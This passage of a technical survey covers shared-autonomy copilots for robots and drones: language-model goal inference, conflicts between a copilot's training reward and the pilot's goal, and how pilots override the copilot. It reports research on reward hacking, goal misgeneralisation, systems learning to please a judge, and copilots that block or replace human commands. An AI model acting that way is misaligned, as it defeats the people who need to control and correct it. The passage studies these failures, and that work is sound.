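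The assistant's dependence on those houses also limits what the $10^{400}$ figure means. The network learned to make predictions by practicing with houses, and the study doesn't test whether the assistant could help someone build a bridge or a statue. The goals are also easy to score, since a program can compare each block with the plan. Adding more possible plans would not help a simulator score a pilot's goal of getting a camera view that looks right. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that chat assistants could use written task descriptions as goals and a language model to judge success, but they haven't tested this.

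### Letting a language model propose the goals

An assistance game normally fixes its set of possible goals before it starts. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) argues that a fixed set can't represent open-ended preferences that change during a conversation, and defines *open-universe assistance games*, which remove this restriction. Several recent robotics systems let the set of goals change by prompting a foundation model for goals a person might have in the current situation.

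Fu and colleagues do this with a *particle filter*, a method that tracks something hidden using a limited set of weighted guesses, or particles. Here each guess is a goal, such as "open the oven". The filter adjusts the weights after every observation and replaces the guesses from time to time. Earlier methods with a fixed list of goals amount to a particle filter that never replaces its guesses.

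To propose goals, the system turns camera images into a written description of the scene and sends it to a language model, together with the goals already completed or rejected. It makes many requests in parallel and groups the answers that mean the same thing. To judge whether it has asked often enough, it estimates the chance that another answer would repeat one it already has:

$$\hat C=1-\frac{f_1}{n}$$

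Here $n$ is the number of answers so far, and $f_1$ is the number of goals that only one answer has named. A large $f_1$ suggests that other goals are still missing. The system stops once $\hat C$ reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once. The starting weight of each remaining goal depends on how many answers named it.

The person's joystick movements then change the weights through Bayes' rule. The system compares the direction of the person's input with the action $a_g$ that the robot itself would take for each goal:

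$$P(a^h\mid s,g)\propto\exp\big[\beta\,(\cos(a^h,a_g)+1)\big]$$

The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. As a made-up example, suppose the robot is holding a sponge and the language model has given 40 answers. Two of them name goals that no other answer named, so $\hat C$ is exactly 0.95 and the system stops asking. The other 38 answers name three goals, and the person then steers towards the table. With $\beta=1$, the weights change as follows:

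| Goal | Answers | Cosine | Starting weight | After one update | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe the plate | 20 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Wipe the table | 12 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Put the sponge in the sink | 6 | −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

The robot starts to help when one weight passes 0.8, here at the third update. The motion is then 10% the robot's command and 90% the person's, so that the person can always override the robot.

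If the person's input has a negative cosine with every goal, the robot infers that the true goal is missing or that its way of helping is wrong. It returns full control to the person and sends the failed goals to the language model so that the next proposals can be different. This test is rather lenient. Because the weights are relative, a goal that fits poorly will still pass 0.8 if the others fit worse. Someone who wants to put the sponge in the microwave may steer roughly towards the table at first, and the robot would then help with wiping. The robot contributes only 10% of the motion, so the mistake does little harm, but correct guesses also help less than they could.

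#### Turning a goal into movement

The robot also needs a way to help with each goal, so Fu and colleagues have the language model write a short program for each one, using basic functions such as moving the arm to a position. When the person completes a goal, the system stores the route they took and uses it to write or improve the program. The person therefore corrects the robot just by steering, though the correction takes effect only on a later attempt.

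Fu and colleagues tested the system in the same 12-person study as SAPS, giving people 90 seconds for each task. In two of the three scenes, the robot started with suitable programs. In the third, it had none, so people had to do everything themselves on the first attempt. By the third attempt, everyone succeeded. But people repeated this scene only with the particle filter, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

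People succeeded about as often with the particle filter as with an unassisted joystick, and took about as long, but they spent less time steering. Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the particle filter to the other methods, and the remaining one preferred the unassisted joystick.

One of those other methods was *CASPER* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to infer from short stretches of a person's steering which object and skill they have in mind. After the person confirms, the robot performs the whole skill by itself. In CASPER's own tests, which included longer tasks with a mobile robot, it improved performance and reduced mental effort compared with direct control. But in the study by Fu and colleagues, it often guessed wrong, and people complained that it "kept interrupting".

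Casper commits to one guess at a time, so every wrong guess means an interruption for the person, while the particle filter can keep several guesses and shift weight between them without interrupting. This may explain the result, but Fu and colleagues ran both systems on the same language model, and Casper might do better with a model chosen for it.

### Speech and history as evidence

A robot may not need to infer the goal of a person who can say it aloud. *Assistron* (Song, Fu and colleagues, 2026) lets people state their current goal in speech, for instance by telling the robot to put the grape in the drawer. An off-the-shelf vision-language-action model then carries out the large movements. These models often choose the right object but fail to grasp it properly, so the system gives the person control when its camera shows that contact is near and the model is about to open or close the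 gripper. The person can also step in at any other time.

During these interventions, the system treats the joystick command $u$ as a noisy measurement of the movement that the person wants:

$$p(a\mid u)\propto p(u\mid a)\,p(a)$$

Here $p(a)$ is how likely the model is to make movement $a$, so the system favours movements that are both likely under the model and consistent with the joystick input. If the model could go left or right around an obstacle, a slight left push on the joystick should select the left route, while averaging might steer the arm into the obstacle. In a test on one task, this method produced significantly shorter paths than averaging or the joystick alone.

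Seventeen novices then used the robot to rearrange a table to match a picture that the robot didn't receive. The percentages are the share of the five subtasks they completed.

| Control | Subtasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands only | 13.7% | Ran out of time |
| Joystick only | 96.3% | 305.9 s |
| Assistron | 91.3% | 324.5 s |

Assistron was slightly slower and less successful than the joystick, but people using it were active for only 56.5% of the time, including time spent speaking. By the paper's figures, active control time fell by about 40% if speech counts and 56% if it doesn't, though the paper describes it as halved. People reported significantly less mental and physical effort with Assistron but trusted it less than the joystick. Those who were slow with the joystick saved the most time. All the participants were able-bodied, so the study can't show how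 well the system would serve its intended users, people with motor impairments.

Speech lets the person propose the goal, which avoids the problem of goals that nobody proposed, but it doesn't give the model new abilities. Song and colleagues acknowledge that small joystick adjustments can't reliably correct a model that has misunderstood the instruction, and that the system may resist movements the model would never make.

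#### What the camera has already shown

Jia, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *I See What You Want*, infer the user's goal from recent camera images and a list of completed steps, without speech. Their model predicts both the current action, such as picking up an apple, and the *mission* it serves, such as putting the apple on a plate. To continue on its own, a robot needs the mission as well as the action, because someone who picks up an apple may want it on a plate or in a basket. The predictions are free text, so the designer doesn't have to list the possible missions in advance.

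The researchers trained the model on 5,500 recordings of robot tasks and tested it on 550 others. They scored each answer by its similarity in meaning to the correct one, with 1 as a perfect match. The model averaged 0.825 for actions and 0.821 for missions. The best scores among six models without this training were 0.581 and 0.564. The trained model's scores fell to 0.726 and 0.717 for actions and missions whose descriptions had not appeared in training.

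The model also did well at the very start of an action. With only the first image of that action and the list of earlier steps, it scored 0.776 for both, compared with 0.855 and 0.849 near the end. The small difference suggests that most of its success comes from the scene and the earlier steps rather than from watching what the person does next. That is useful when the person wants something typical, but gives less reason to expect early help with an unusual goal.

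On a real robot, the person reviewed the predicted mission and, if it was right, let a vision-language-action model continue. In five trials on each of five tasks, people spent 34.6% less time steering than when GPT-4o made the predictions, and 39.8% less than when GPT-5.6 Luna did. The robot had been trained on at least 100 demonstrations of each task, so only the inference of the goal was new to the system. Jia and colleagues note that the robot moved more slowly than a skilled operator, so less steering didn't always mean a faster result. Their model gives no reliable estimate of its confidence, so the person's approval is important.

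#### Judging the driver's plan

Waiting for approval may take too long in driving. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) gives a vision-language model three camera images, a description of what the driver is doing and the plan of an automated driving system. The model infers what the driver intends, then chooses the driver's plan, the automated plan or a combination. For example, if the driver steers across a solid yellow line to avoid an opening car door, the model can allow the manoeuvre and add a return to the lane.

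Nguyen and colleagues tested their method on staged scenarios with a simulated driver. The method accepted every correct plan, but when only a quarter of the driver's plans were correct, one in five of the plans it accepted was wrong. In a survey with 38 responses, people agreed with its decisions 92% of the time. In a driving simulator, the collision rate fell from 46.1% with automated driving alone to 38.9% with the combined system. Some of that gain may come just from adding a human plan. The researchers also acknowledge that they did little testing with people driving in real time.

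### How this compares with relaxing the goal

| | Relaxed goal | AssistanceZero | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the designer provides | A reward or constraint that holds for all goals | Many goals that a computer can score, and a simulated human | A language model, and basic movements from which it can build skills |
| Computation during use | A small network | A larger network with memory | A language model running alongside a faster controller |
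| Help before the goal is clear | Whatever the goals share | Actions that suit most of the likely plans | None until one goal reaches a weight of 0.8 |
| If the true goal was never considered | Help continues if the shared constraint still applies | Predictions follow the goals used in training | Control returns to the person if no proposed goal fits |

Prediction speed matters most when a machine can fail quickly. The model built by Jia and colleagues takes about 0.7 seconds per prediction, compared with 1.9 to 3.5 seconds for the two GPT models. In Lunar Lander, 0.7 seconds is 35 steps, long enough for a bad tilt to become a crash. Fu and colleagues avoid the delay by running the language model at a slower rate than the controller. This works for tabletop tasks because the robot arm can wait safely for the model's output. A falling lander needs a copilot that can keep it upright during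 the delay, whatever the pilot's goal is.

The particle filter's 0.8 threshold also repeats a weakness of the blending method that Javdani and colleagues tested. Even if every likely goal begins with picking up the sponge, the robot won't help with that until one goal passes the threshold. AssistanceZero represents specific goals and can still help early, for example by digging a foundation, which suits almost any house. Averaging over the proposed goals, as hindsight optimisation does, would be a natural way to let the particle filter do the same.

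Keeping the full goal is most useful once the shared part of the task is done. A copilot with a relaxed goal can hold an arm steady for as long as necessary, but its goal doesn't include picking up the next block. An assistant that predicts the plan can finish a wall while the person starts on the roof, but it can also finish the wrong wall if its prediction is wrong. This mistake is easy to correct in Minecraft, where the player breaks a block and the assistant updates its prediction, but a robot can't undo pouring coffee into the wrong cup.

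## When the human's goal conflicts with the training goal

Training on a relaxed goal assumes that the pilot also wants whatever the copilot learned to protect. What happens when that assumption fails depends on how the two goals differ:

| How the goals relate | Example | What the pilot can do |
|---|---|---|
| The relaxed goal is part of the true goal | The copilot keeps the lander upright, and the pilot wants to land upright at the flags | Steer towards the flags |
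| The relaxed goal is silent about something that matters | The copilot keeps a drone level, its reward ignores the battery, and the pilot needs enough charge to get home | Save power, if the copilot's corrections leave any to save |
| The relaxed goal penalises something the true goal requires | The copilot's reward favours slow flight, and the pilot has to arrive within ten seconds | Very little, unless the pilot can override the copilot |

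A training reward that leaves out something the pilot cares about often does no harm. If a drone can level itself gently or with a burst of power, a copilot whose reward ignores the battery isn't trained to prefer either, and it may well pick the gentle way. A reward that penalizes something the pilot needs is worse, because the copilot then works against the pilot, and more training makes it better at doing so. Whether the two goals conflict can also change during a flight, since slow flight may suit the pilot until something becomes urgent.

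### Ten seconds to reach a swimmer

Suppose a drone is carrying a life jacket to a swimmer who can stay afloat for ten more seconds. The copilot practised on flights where nothing was urgent, and its reward favours slow, level flight. The pilot can brake, coast or thrust. These made-up values are for one moment in the flight, and the true values take the swimmer into account:

| Action | Copilot's value | After subtracting the lowest | True value |
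|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Coast | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Thrust | 2 | 0 | 9 |

Under the 2018 tolerance rule, an action passes here if its shifted value is at least $8(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the tolerance. Coasting passes once $\alpha$ reaches 0.375. Thrust has a shifted value of 0, so it passes only at $\alpha=1$. If the pilot presses thrust at $\alpha=0.6$, the drone coasts (assuming that coasting counts as closer to thrust than braking does), and the pilot gets a true value of 4 instead of 9. At $\alpha=0.2$, the drone brakes, and the true value is 1.

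The same is true of any action that the copilot ranks last. Subtracting the lowest value always leaves that action with 0, and the threshold is above 0 whenever $\alpha$ is below 1 and the values are not all equal. A pilot therefore can't allow the action by raising the tolerance a little. The only setting that allows it, $\alpha = 1$, also allows every mistake.

The action the copilot ranks last is usually bad. For example, firing the wrong thruster tips an already tilting lander further over, and blocking that action is one of the most useful things the rule does. The rule causes problems in the rare moments when the copilot's ranking is reversed.

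Practising with deadlines would help, provided the copilot could recognise one from the pilot's inputs. If $p$ is the probability of a deadline given what the copilot observes, the average values are

$$\text{brake: }10-9p,\qquad \text{coast: }7-3p,\qquad \text{thrust: }2+7p$$

At $p=0.5$, all three averages equal 5.5. Thrust ranks last when $p$ is lower and first when it is higher. Suppose one practice flight in ten had a deadline, and pilots pressed thrust 80% of the time on those flights and 10% of the time on the others. A single press then raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.47. The averages become about 5.8, 5.6 and 5.3, so the copilot's estimates only slightly favour braking, but thrust is still last, so the rule still blocks it. A second press would raise $p$ to 0.88 and put thrust first. But the 2018 network has no memory, so it would treat the second press like the first.

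### The drone that stayed in the air

Schaff and Walter's 2020 tests on a simulated drone provide the clearest measured example of a copilot trained to encourage the wrong behaviour. As in Lunar Lander, their general reward penalised crashes and encouraged slow, level flight. But a quadrotor has to tilt to move sideways and pick up speed to reach a distant sphere before time runs out, so the reward discouraged part of what the pilot had to do.

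Before testing people, the researchers paired three simulated pilots with three copilots and ran 1,000 episodes for each pair. The laggy pilot repeats its last action 80% of the time, the noisy pilot acts at random half the time, and the imitation pilot copies human novices. Each copilot is named after the pilot it trained with.

| Copilot | Laggy pilot: success | Laggy pilot: crashes | Noisy pilot: success | Noisy pilot: crashes | Imitation pilot: success | Imitation pilot: crashes |
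|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.676 | 0.234 | 0.772 | 0.212 | 0.018 | 0.900 |
| Laggy | 0.060 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.183 |
| Noisy | 0.700 | 0.202 | 0.917 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.758 |
| Imitation | 0.686 | 0.200 | 0.868 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.001 |

The laggy copilot cut the laggy pilot's crash rate from 0.234 to 0.008, but it also cut the success rate from 0.676 to 0.060. The share of flights that ended in neither a crash nor a success rose from 9% to 93%. Schaff and Walter describe this copilot as a strong stabilising force that prevents crashes at the expense of successes. The average reward improved from −24 to −0.3, apparently because a crash lowers the score far more than missing the sphere does. Judged only by its crash rate or its reward, the copilot would have seemed a great improvement.

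All three copilots had the same general reward, and the other two left the laggy pilot's success rate roughly unchanged, so the reward alone didn't cause the collapse. The choice of training pilot mattered too. But the imitation copilot had a similar effect on the imitation pilot, whose flights ended in neither success nor a crash 99.6% of the time. The drone study with people also used the imitation copilot, and participants often complained about being overridden and about timeouts. It still helped some of them succeed, perhaps because a person can change tactics when the drone doesn't respond, which a program that copies novices can't do.

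*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) offers a general explanation of why steadiness can take priority over the task. It analyses a reward that includes a small bonus for an *instrumental goal*, something useful only as a step towards the real one. In its main example, even a small bonus can make staying at the instrumental goal the best policy, because the agent collects the bonus repeatedly, whereas it is rewarded for reaching the real goal only once and then receives little for a long time. Imagine a lander that earns 0.2 points for every time step of steady flight and 100 points for landing, which ends the episode. Hovering for 1,000 time steps earns 200 points, more than the 100 for landing, even though steady flight was only supposed to help the lander get down.

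Schaff and Walter's method partly protects against this, since training doesn't push the copilot to collect more general reward once it reaches the required threshold. The protection is weaker for a pilot whose flights keep falling below the threshold. How much a timeout matters depends on the job. For a drone above a crowd, hovering until the pilot gives up is acceptable, but for the swimmer a timeout is no better than a crash.

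### No way out of the wrong goal

A copilot that infers the pilot's goal can also work against the pilot, even when its reward is good. Aronson and Short's analysis, described earlier, showed that assistance can confine a robot to the region between its listed goals. In the robot arm that Jeon and colleagues built for eating tasks, the joystick itself can become unable to move the arm elsewhere.

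Their system changes what the joystick does as the robot becomes more confident. In a simulated test, an arm stands in front of two coffee cups, and the person can only press left or right. At first, left and right choose between the cups. Once the robot is confident about the cup, the same inputs choose how to grasp it, anywhere from the top to the side. This lets a very limited joystick control both choices. But suppose the person steers towards the left cup until the robot is confident, and then decides to take the right cup. Both inputs now adjust the grasp on the left cup, so the person can't steer to the right one.

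Jeon and colleagues simulated people who headed for the wrong cup for a while before changing their minds. The longer they waited to switch, the harder it was to reach the other cup, and eventually they couldn't get there at all. These simulated people steered almost perfectly after the change, so clumsiness did not cause the failures.

The remedy is to reward the system, during training, for keeping every goal within reach of the joystick. For each situation, let $p(g)$ be the share of possible inputs that move the arm towards goal $g$. The training loss becomes

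$$\mathcal{L}=\|e_a\|^2+\lambda\sum_g p(g)\log p(g)$$

Here $e_a$ is the error in reproducing the demonstrated movements, and $\lambda$ weights the second term, the negative of the entropy. The entropy is 0 if every input leads to the left cup, but 0.88 bits if 70% lead to the left cup and 30% to the right, which makes the loss lower. With this term, simulated people could switch cups even after the robot had inferred the wrong one from their inputs. However, some inputs that could have refined the grasp are now needed for switching cups.

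The entropy term only helps with goals that the system has. When Jeon and colleagues added a cup that was absent from the demonstrations, the arm still went to the old one. They worked around this by translating the arm's position relative to the new cup into the equivalent position relative to a familiar cup, which left an error of about 11% of the distance between the two cups. But someone has to give the robot the new cup's position, so this doesn't help when only the person knows about the goal.

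### The drawer next to the notepad

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey) describes a person trying to open a drawer with a robot arm that hadn't been told about that task. The robot used Bayesian inference with two known goals, a notepad and a roll of tape. The drawer and the notepad were both in front of the arm, so at first the robot moved the right way, but it inferred with high confidence that the person wanted the notepad. When the person turned towards the drawer, the robot kept pulling back towards the notepad, until the two commands cancelled out and the arm stopped moving. This is a single illustration, and the paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

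The same paper works out how far from the goal such a tug of war ends. Let the robot's share of control be $\beta$, its old goal $g$ and the person's new goal $g^*$. If each of them commands a speed proportional to the remaining distance, the arm's position $s$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{s}=\beta(g-s)+(1-\beta)(g^*-s)$$

Setting this to zero gives the point where the arm stops:

$$|g^*-s|=\beta\,|g^*-g|$$

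If the notepad is 50 centimetres from the drawer handle and the robot has 60% of the control, the arm stops 30 centimetres from the handle. Limiting the robot to 20% reduces that to 10 centimetres. The formula describes a pilot who steers as if the robot weren't helping, whereas a real pilot would probably push harder or aim beyond the handle. It still shows the value of firmly limiting the robot's share of control, which the tolerance rule doesn't do. With a limit, the pilot's command always moves the arm a little, even if the robot is completely wrong.

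The other way to shrink the error is for the robot's confidence to fall when the person does something unfamiliar. This works best when the new goal is far from the old ones and worst when it is close to one, as the drawer was to the notepad, because the inputs then look almost the same. Oddly, steering erratically towards the new goal reduces the predicted error, since erratic inputs are easier to tell apart from those for the old goals.

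#### Learning the task the next time

SARI (shared autonomy across repeated interaction) is based on the idea that people repeat the tasks that matter to them. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) point out in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* that a robot with a fixed list of tasks gets no better at opening the fridge however many times its user opens it. SARI records each session and trains three networks on the recordings. The first summarises the person's recent inputs as a task, the second predicts what the person would do next in that task, and the third detects whether the inputs resemble anything from earlier sessions. The more familiar the inputs look, the more control the robot takes. The third network is trained on real recordings and distorted copies of them, which stand in for unfamiliar behaviour.

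Ten people used SARI to reach two known goals, the notepad and the tape, and to do two new tasks, reaching a cup and opening the drawer. On the known goals, SARI reduced the time people spent steering about as much as Bayesian inference did. On the new tasks, people did everything themselves at first. After six repetitions of the drawer task, the robot had learned to reduce their steering significantly. It also retained the original goals.

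In another study, ten more people tried to pour soup with an arm trained only to drop a lemon into a pan. They later tried to stir the pan with an arm trained only on the lemon and soup tasks. The study compared SARI with Zurek and colleagues' situational confidence assistance (CASA), which is designed to return control when no known task explains the person's inputs. CASA often didn't return it. On tasks it hadn't been trained on, its average share of control stayed close to the permitted maximum of 60%, and people took significantly longer than they did without help. SARI's confidence was significantly lower, and nine of the ten people preferred it. Jonnavittula and colleagues developed SARI and set up both systems, so CASA might do better in an independent test. Still, the result suggests that a rule for returning control depends on the system's ability to recognise that it is wrong.

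A system can also give back control too readily. In the 2021 experiments, one robot estimated its confidence from how much its predictions varied. It rarely helped with lifting a glass, a task it had seen five times, because small differences from the earlier sessions lowered that estimate. Learning more skills can also reduce performance. In tests with up to eight kitchen skills, SARI performed worse as the number of skills grew, partly because the arm passes through similar positions in different skills.

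Learning through repetition suits the fridge. It does nothing for the swimmer, who needs the life jacket on the first attempt.

### Why an incomplete reward can do damage

Research on AI alignment has studied the same mismatch for agents that act alone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and an agent whose reward mentions only $J < L$ of them. It gives conditions under which optimising that reward indefinitely makes the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains that the damage comes from combining an incomplete reward with shared resources.

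The battery is such a resource. Suppose a drone has ten units of charge to divide between steadying itself and searching for a missing hiker, and the pilot's utility is the product of the two amounts. The copilot's reward counts only steadiness:

| Charge spent on steadiness | Charge spent on searching | Copilot's reward | Pilot's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

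The reward neither penalises nor encourages searching. But searching and the rewarded activity use the same battery, so optimising the reward eventually leaves no charge for searching. A training goal that omits something the pilot wants can therefore conflict with the pilot's goal if the copilot pursues it far enough.

Copilots have some protection because they are supposed to change the pilot's commands as little as possible. This resembles one remedy in Hadfield-Menell's thesis, limiting the agent's impact on the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that another remedy, letting the person revise the reward as problems appear, can lead to better results than a fixed reward. SARI similarly adds new tasks between sessions, but it does so by adding demonstrations rather than changing a reward.

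Always obeying the person isn't a full solution either. In another model in the thesis, a robot takes orders from a person who sometimes makes mistakes, and it can do better than the person only by sometimes disobeying. But if the robot's model of the person leaves out something they care about, the robot will always have some chance of choosing wrongly, however long it watches them, because its model can't represent the missing feature.

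#### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, also part of the thesis, takes the written reward as a clue to what the designer wanted and not as the last word. The designer chose it with particular training conditions in mind, so it reveals something about those conditions and much less about others. If $\tilde R$ is the written reward, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $R^*$ the true reward, Bayes' rule gives

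$$p(R^*\mid\tilde R,\tilde M)\ \propto\ p(\tilde R\mid R^*,\tilde M)\,p(R^*)$$

In the swimmer example, the designer penalised speed in a simulator without deadlines. The designer may have wanted slow flight always, or only when there is time for it. Either goal would have led to the same penalty, so a copilot that starts with even odds on the two goals keeps them. Brake, coast and thrust then have the same average value of 5.5. After subtraction, all three are worth 0, so every action passes the tolerance rule at any setting. The pilot's thrust goes through, whereas a copilot that takes the reward literally would block it completely.

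The tie at 5.5 depends on the numbers chosen, and a prior of 60% for "always slow" would bring the block back. The designer also has to include "slow only when there is time" among the possible readings, which requires some idea of what the reward might have missed. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that keeping track of uncertainty about goals would already be useful in present systems, but that current inference methods were inadequate for systems advanced enough to be a serious threat.

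### A correct reward and the wrong lesson

A copilot may fail to respect the deadline even if its reward includes it. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions, after training in which that goal and the right one led to the same behaviour. In the usual example, a program plays a game in which a coin is always at the end of the level, and it learns to run to the end. When the coin is moved, the program still avoids the obstacles but runs past the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts this with *misspecification*, where the reward itself is wrong, and notes that a system can suffer from both. A speed penalty that applies even to urgent flights is misspecified. If the reward exempts urgent flights but training rarely included them, the copilot may learn to fly slowly even when a flight is urgent.

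A game with keys and chests is closer to the copilot's situation. Opening a chest uses up a key, and only chests earn reward. According to the Alignment Newsletter, Matthew Barnett proposed the game to test whether a program would learn to value keys for their own sake. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports that programs trained with twice as many chests as keys collected every key when keys were plentiful, even though half of them were useless. Stability is useful on nearly every practice flight, so a copilot could similarly learn to pursue it even when the pilot needs something else.

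*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary training allows this whenever the situations that would reveal the problem are rare enough. Suppose each flight is scored from 0 to 1, and one practice flight in 100 has a deadline. A copilot that always flies slowly, but is otherwise perfect, loses at most 0.01 on average. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average score, it may stop at this copilot. If 90% of real flights have deadlines, and flying slowly loses more than half a point on each of them, the same copilot falls more than 0.45 short of the best average. The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on which behaviour is easier for the network to learn.

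The proposed remedy is to train the system on situations where it has high *regret*, which is the gap between its score and the best score possible in that situation. A second program searches for these situations. A copilot that always flies slowly has high regret on urgent flights, so it would train on more and more of them until it learned to hurry. If both programs do their jobs almost perfectly, the theory guarantees a nearly optimal score in any mix of the available situations. In experiments with simple grid worlds, such as one where a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner, systems trained with existing versions of the method misgeneralised less than those trained the ordinary way, but sometimes still failed.

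The method assumes that training can produce the revealing situations and that the reward is right when they occur. Both assumptions are problematic for a copilot whose designer has removed the goal. If the reward is for slow flight, braking above a drowning swimmer has zero regret, so the search would never select that flight. Training with a hidden goal is more promising, because the score can still depend on the deadline. However, a copilot that can't observe the deadline will have some regret whatever it does, which weakens the guarantee.

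#### Goals that survive later training

A designer who discovers the problem might retrain the copilot on urgent flights. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to doubt that retraining would replace the old goal. They trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes. Most were trained to find one combination of shape and colour, then another. They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, drawn from 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

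The agents had consistent preferences, even between pairs of objects they had never encountered. In 89.73% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one an agent would choose more often. After training on the second target, agents still placed some value on features of the first, even when the second target didn't have them. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more, and valued the new feature less than it would have otherwise.

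The 2018 copilots for people also learned in two stages, first without a pilot and then with one. If flight control works like the mazes, a copilot that learned steadiness first could keep overvaluing it, and could be slower to learn to hurry because urgent flights also need some steadiness. Nobody has shown this in shared autonomy, and flying with a person is very different from finding a red cross in an eight-by-eight maze. Training copilots on calm and urgent flights in both orders would be an easy test.

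The ambiguity remains even if the pilot marks successes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows that a system trained on correct judgements may learn either to be right or to produce whatever the judge would approve, since both score perfectly as long as the judge makes no mistakes. A copilot trained with a success button could similarly learn to produce landings that look good from the pilot's camera. Language models can also learn accidental patterns in their training data. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model trained on questions whose right answer was always option A learned to choose by position.

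### Whether the human can put it right

All of these results concern systems that act alone, whereas a copilot shares control with a human pilot. If the relaxed goal is only incomplete, the pilot can correct any mismatch by steering differently. If it conflicts with the pilot's goal, the pilot has to notice the problem, have enough time to react, and be able to override the copilot.

It can be hard for pilots to notice that a copilot is overriding them, because they see one movement that results from two commands. Schaff and Walter's placebo was rated poorly for consistency, which suggests that people don't always know what is causing the craft's behaviour. If a copilot made every push slightly weaker, the pilot might think the drone was just heavy. The people who flew the simulated drone did notice the overriding, however, but didn't have a good enough way to use that information.

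Even an alert pilot can run out of time. Suppose the life jacket must reach the swimmer within ten seconds, and the flight takes six at full thrust. If the copilot brakes the drone to a hover, and the pilot spends three seconds working out why it has stopped and two finding the override, the life jacket arrives a second too late, although the pilot did everything right. With the notepad and the drawer, the person could have stopped and started again, and the delay would only have been frustrating.

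Whether an override is possible depends on how the system combines the commands. If the pilot insists on an action that the copilot rates worst, this happens:

| Way of sharing control | What becomes of the pilot's command |
|---|---|
| Tolerance rule with $\alpha$ below 1 | The copilot replaces it |
| Residual correction | The copilot can cancel it, unless the designer limits the size of the correction |
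| IDA | The copilot replaces it if its own action is better for every listed goal |
| Blending with a limit on the robot's share | The pilot's share always gets through |
| Takeover | It goes through unchanged |

Letting the pilot override the copilot at any time also lets the pilot crash. Suppose that out of every 100 presses the copilot would block, 99 are mistakes and one is a response to an emergency. Blocking them all prevents 99 errors but makes one emergency worse. Allowing them all lets the pilot respond to the emergency but also lets the 99 errors through. Which is better depends on how bad each outcome is, and the copilot has no information about this if its reward leaves out the emergency.

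A separate override, such as a button that the pilot has to hold down, would do better than either. People rarely hold a button by accident, so it would show that the pilot's input is deliberate, which an ordinary press of the thrust key doesn't. The 2018 quadrotor study partly did this by giving the pilot full control during every key press, but that also switched off the copilot's protection whenever the pilot was steering. A separate override would keep that protection during ordinary flying. However, the button takes time to reach, and a pilot who is struggling with the controls may not have a finger free.

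The pilot can also convey only limited information about the goal. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell named human cognitive limits as one of the main constraints on communicating goals to a machine, and argued for designing systems on the assumption that people will keep overseeing and adjusting them. For a copilot, that could mean recording every override and checking later whether the reward was missing something. If a drone service found dozens of overrides on urgent flights, it would have good reason to add deadlines to the copilot's training, which would help on later urgent flights.

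## When the human in training differs from the human in use

Adding urgent flights to training changes the situations a copilot practises, but the pilots it practises with matter too, even if it doesn't need their goals. Schaff and Walter's copilot, for instance, learns to satisfy its constraint only with its practice pilots. If they usually brake in time, the copilot can learn to leave a fast descent alone for a moment. If a novice then fails to brake, the craft may be too low for the copilot to stop the fall. The 2018 copilot depends on its practice pilots in this way too, and it also learns from them how key presses relate to the goal.

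### Building a surrogate pilot

A *surrogate pilot* is a simulated human used in training or testing. Reddy et al. (2018) and Schaff and Walter (2020) both used laggy and noisy pilots, which are impaired versions of a program that is given the goal. The laggy pilot repeats its last action 85% of the time in the 2018 paper and 80% in the 2020 paper, while the noisy pilot acts at random 30% and 50% of the time, respectively.

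These pilots react late or slip, but they are otherwise experts, unlike real novices. Schaff and Walter therefore also copied real novices, using 100 episodes of Lunar Lander from nine people and 30 episodes of the drone task from 14 people. For each person, they trained a small network to predict that person's commands from the state, a method called *behavioural cloning*. While the copilot trained, the simulator switched between these clones at random, on average once every 1,000 steps.

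The clones flew very badly. Some of this bad flying was useful, because the copilot needs to practise with human-like errors. But a clone learns only from states that its human visited, and its own mistakes take it into other states. If each step had a 1% chance of taking it into an unfamiliar state, only 5% of flights would still be in familiar states after 300 steps, or six seconds. Once there, the clone has no examples to copy, whereas a person could work out what to do.

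### The 2018 pairings

Reddy and colleagues trained four copilots, each with a different practice pilot, and tested each copilot with all four pilots for 100 episodes of Lunar Lander. The "none" pilot never presses anything. The numbers are success rates:

| Test pilot | Copilot practised with no pilot | With the sensor pilot | With the laggy pilot | With the noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 18% | 0% | 10% |
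| Sensor | 2% | 46% | 0% | 10% |
| Laggy | 29% | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Noisy | 4% | 23% | 23% | 21% |

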